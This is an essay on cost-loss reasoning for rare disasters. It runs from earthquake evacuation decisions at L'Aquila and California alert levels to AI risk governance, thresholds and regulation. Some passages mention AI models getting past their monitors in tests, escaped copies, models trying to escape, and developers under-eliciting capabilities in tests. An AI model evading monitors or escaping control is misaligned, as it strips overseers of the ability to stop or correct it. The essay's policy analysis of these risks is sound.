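Some measures are worthwhile at very low probabilities. Douglas and Azarbakht cite rough estimates for Ferrara, Italy, during the nearby 2012 earthquakes. Bringing in more soldiers and firefighters would have cost €5,000 and avoided a loss of €1 million, so it was worth doing if the chance of that loss was above 0.5%. Removing the stocks from a petrochemical plant would have cost €20,000 and avoided a loss of €20 million, which gives a break-even probability of 0.1%.

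Douglas and Azarbakht then mapped where in Europe such measures would pay for themselves before a large earthquake. Measures that cost less than 1% of the avoidable loss would pay for themselves in the more earthquake-prone parts of the Mediterranean. In northern Europe, they would have to cost even less, or the probability would have to rise by a very large amount. A measure that is already worthwhile at the usual probability is worth taking permanently, without waiting for a forecast.

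### Whether to evacuate L'Aquila

*When are mitigation actions warranted* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) applied cost-benefit analysis to the tremors before the L'Aquila earthquake. The tremors had clearly raised the probability of a large earthquake, but not by enough to justify evacuating even the vulnerable buildings. The paper concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective, and that future measures should concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

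In *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (2016), Gulia, Tormann and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for the weakest buildings. They noticed that the tremors had become larger on average as well as more frequent. Near L'Aquila, *b* in the Gutenberg-Richter law fell from 1.0 to 0.66 in the week before the main earthquake. The smallest tremors in the analysis had a magnitude of 1.3, five units below the main earthquake, so the change in *b* multiplied the estimated rate of earthquakes that large by 10^(0.34 × 5), or about 50.

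Gulia and colleagues' model gave a 0.45% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more on the last day before the earthquake, while two ETAS models gave 0.005% and 0.01%. They valued a life at $1 million and compared the risk with several possible costs of evacuation. Three days before the earthquake, the risk to people in buildings of dry stone, adobe or mud was already high enough to justify spending $50 per person per day on evacuating them.

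At those values, evacuating someone is worthwhile if their chance of dying that day is above 50 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. When the chance of an earthquake is 0.45%, this includes anyone whose building is weak enough to give them more than a 1.1% chance of dying if one strikes. When the chance of an earthquake is 0.01%, that threshold rises to 50%. Valuing a life at $10 million, which is closer to what US government agencies use, lowers the 50% to 5%.

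Gulia and colleagues made these calculations after the earthquake, when they knew which sequence of tremors to examine. They say the model needs testing on many past sequences, including those that did not lead to a large earthquake, and then on future ones. Officials in 2009 had no tested forecast that would have justified an evacuation.

They had a better case for encouraging families to keep sleeping outside after strong tremors. Published estimates of the three-day probability on the eve of the earthquake range from about 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 100. If someone in a weak house had a 5% chance of dying in the earthquake, their risk of death was between about 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 6,000 a night. A person who valued their life at €1 million and would have paid €10 to avoid a night in the car should have gone outside for any risk above 1 in 100,000.

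### Alert levels agreed in advance

Officials may not weigh costs and losses the way the rule requires. After the L'Aquila convictions, the authorities in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, responded to small tremors by evacuating residents as a precaution. BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* describes residents sleeping in cars and school shelters while hospitals and care homes stood empty. No earthquake came, and everyone went home the next day. Franco Gabrielli, then head of the Civil Protection Department, called the alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". If officials could go to prison over a missed earthquake but face no penalty for a needless evacuation, they have a reason to evacuate too often.

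Jordan and colleagues recommend that governments decide beforehand which measures to take at which probabilities, and base those decisions on costs and benefits where possible. Officials would then have less room to improvise under pressure, and could point to the agreed plan if people blamed them afterwards. A probability far too low to justify evacuation can still justify checking emergency supplies, even if 99% of the alerts at that level are false.

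California has had four alert levels since 1991, based on the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more on the southern San Andreas fault within three days:

| Level | Three-day probability |
|---|---:|
| D | 0.1% to 1% |
| C | 1% to 5% |
| B | 5% to 25% |
| A | Over 25% |

The state issued about ten level C alerts in the first 20 years and normally issued no alerts at level D. But the alert level did not determine what officials did next. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake near Bombay Beach in 2001 led to a public advisory, while the magnitude 4.8 earthquake of 2009, which was closer to the fault, did not.

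### Building codes for AI

AI's closest counterparts to building codes are measures that help in many kinds of disaster and don't depend on knowing when one will come. Strong security makes it harder for criminals or hostile states to steal a model. Incident reporting lets other developers fix a fault before it causes more harm, and a tested emergency plan can limit the damage from a fault that everyone missed.

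Engineers in other industries test such protection against specific failures. Touzet and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Nuclear engineers must show that a reactor can survive the loss of its coolant even if the most important safety system fails at the same time. An AI regulator could require a developer to stop every copy of a model on its own computers within an hour, with the main monitoring system switched off. Passing the test would not show that the developer could stop a copy that had escaped, or one that behaved differently in a real emergency.

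AI rules would also need faster revision than building codes. In the United States, engineers used the 2008 national hazard model to revise recommended standards in 2009, and expected those standards to enter the model building codes in 2012. States and cities could then adopt the codes. Four years is a short time for a fault, but if the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double 13 times in that period.

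Temporary measures include delaying a release, limiting who can use a model, or postponing the start of training, as Anthropic did with the pretraining of its next model. Developers could agree on alert levels for these measures too. If a model got past its monitor in one of 1,000 tests, they might add a second monitor, and if it did so in one of 100, they might stop using it outside the laboratory. Such levels would use the rate of test failures in place of the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can yet calculate from test results.

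Because the danger from a model doesn't fade by itself the way aftershocks do, such measures should end only when people have tested the model, repaired it or strengthened defences against it.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards. For example, a developer might promise extra security for any model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

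Other industries use numerical risk thresholds. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

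Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because they limit the risk itself, which is what people care about. Setting a risk threshold also makes a developer decide how much risk is acceptable before it has a profitable model waiting for release. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them.

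Suppose a government allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that terrorists will use a certain model to kill more than 1,000 people. If ten groups are likely to try each year, each group's chance of success can be no higher than about 1 in 100,000. Experts might judge that a group would reach that chance with the help of a model that can correct mistakes in a particular laboratory procedure. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and the developer can test for it directly.

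The test is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. If 100 groups try instead of ten, the same threshold allows ten times as much risk. But the government can at least see which assumption was wrong and change the threshold.

### What the rules require

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless they took enough precautions. The companies could base these thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk or the safeguards in place. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most chose capabilities.

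That was still largely true in September 2026, according to Jackson and colleagues. When a model crosses a company's threshold, the company may have to pause the model's release or tighten security, but few thresholds depend on a probability.

Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice agree to model and estimate the systemic risks from their most advanced models. They must also define measurable risk tiers, based on capabilities, and use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers may include risk estimates, but the code does not set a maximum probability.

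California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and what they do to reduce that risk. The law sets a minimum severity for a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". A developer that estimated the yearly chance at 1% and one that estimated it at 1 in 100,000 could both argue that they had complied. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. Like SB 53 and the EU code, it sets no numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

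### Losses that nobody can recover from

The cost-loss rule works best for decisions that people make many times. A town that follows it for centuries will pay for many unnecessary precautions, but will save more than it spends. After each earthquake, engineers can also see which buildings failed and correct their estimates. Human extinction would leave nobody to correct the estimates and no later savings to offset the loss.

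Insurers can pay for earthquake damage in one region with premiums from regions that were not hit. They could not do this after a global catastrophe, which would hit every region at once, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

Extinction also makes L so large that the rule becomes hard to use. Eight billion lives valued at $1 million each come to $8 quadrillion, so a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth $8 million, and far more if future generations were counted. But no one can tell whether a measure lowers the chance by one in a billion or one in a trillion, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess.

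People have a stronger reason to wait for better information when a decision is irreversible. Suppose releasing a model would bring €20 billion in benefits, but there is a 1% chance that it has a hidden fault that would cause €1,000 billion in damage. The expected damage is €10 billion, so releasing the model has an expected net benefit of €10 billion and looks better than never releasing it.

Now suppose the developer could spend six months testing the model, at a cost of €2 billion, and would find the fault half the time if there was one. It would then release the model with a probability of 99.5%:

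(0.995 × €20 billion) − (0.005 × €1,000 billion) − €2 billion = €12.9 billion

Waiting is better by €2.9 billion. This is consistent with the rule if the developer includes waiting among the options, as Iervolino's version requires. Waiting would be less valuable if the developer could safely release the model, watch for trouble and withdraw it in time, which it can't do with open weights.

### Who decides and who makes the estimate

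A mayor's decision about evacuation mostly affects people who can vote the mayor out, whereas an AI developer's decision affects people all over the world, most of whom will never have a say in it. Suppose the developer in the last example would receive all of the model's benefits but could lose no more than €300 billion, the company's entire value. Releasing the model immediately would be worth €17 billion to the company, and waiting would be worth €16.4 billion. The company would do better by releasing the model immediately, although the world would be better off if it waited.

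This is one reason Koessler and colleagues regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Adding up harms and benefits can also hide unfairness, since a small gain for many people can outweigh a serious danger to a few. Some regulators therefore protect particular groups. For instance, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

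A government could set the limit and still leave the developer to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that this would encourage artificially low estimates. For example, the limit might be 0.1% and a developer's honest estimate 0.3%, calculated by multiplying five uncertain factors. Reducing each factor by 30% would lower the estimate to about 0.05%, and each change might look reasonable to a reviewer who saw it separately.

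Developers can manipulate capability tests too, for example by not trying hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. But an outside tester with access to the model can repeat the test, which is much easier than checking an estimate of how many terrorists will try to use the model. Touzet and colleagues suggest a system in which developers build a risk model, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance.

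### Prohibitions and numerical limits

Some people would rather ban the most dangerous kinds of AI than set a limit on their risk. They can point to the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, no matter how carefully a country manages the danger. The EU's AI Act also bans some uses of AI, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for clear, verifiable limits that would apply everywhere.

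The case for prohibition is strongest when a loss is irreversible and its probability is unknown. A developer can't escape a ban by changing five numbers in a risk model, and the public doesn't have to agree that cheaper software justifies some chance of extinction. Inspectors may find it easier to check whether a company has broken a ban than whether its risk estimate of 0.05% is right.

Supporters of numerical limits reply that a ban doesn't account for what people would lose, such as help finding and fixing software flaws. Bans can be as vague as any other rule, since someone must decide when help with a weapon becomes "meaningful". They also don't reduce the risk to zero, because people break them or make mistakes.

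Numerical limits suit harms that are common enough to count, such as fraud and ransomware, because regulators can compare the estimates with what happens. They are a poor main safeguard against extinction while experts' estimates of that risk differ 250-fold, because a regulator would have no reliable way to tell which models met a limit such as 1 in 10,000.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. Aircraft engineers understand their designs well enough to show that a plane will climb on its remaining engines if one fails. But AI developers train models instead of designing each part, so they can't guarantee that a model will never try to escape. A law that demanded this guarantee today would ban every advanced model.

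Narrower prohibitions are more practical. A government could forbid developers from publishing the weights of any model above a capability threshold, or from using such a model before outsiders had tested the emergency plan for shutting it down. Inspectors could check compliance with both rules without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, although the government would still need some idea of the risk to set the threshold.
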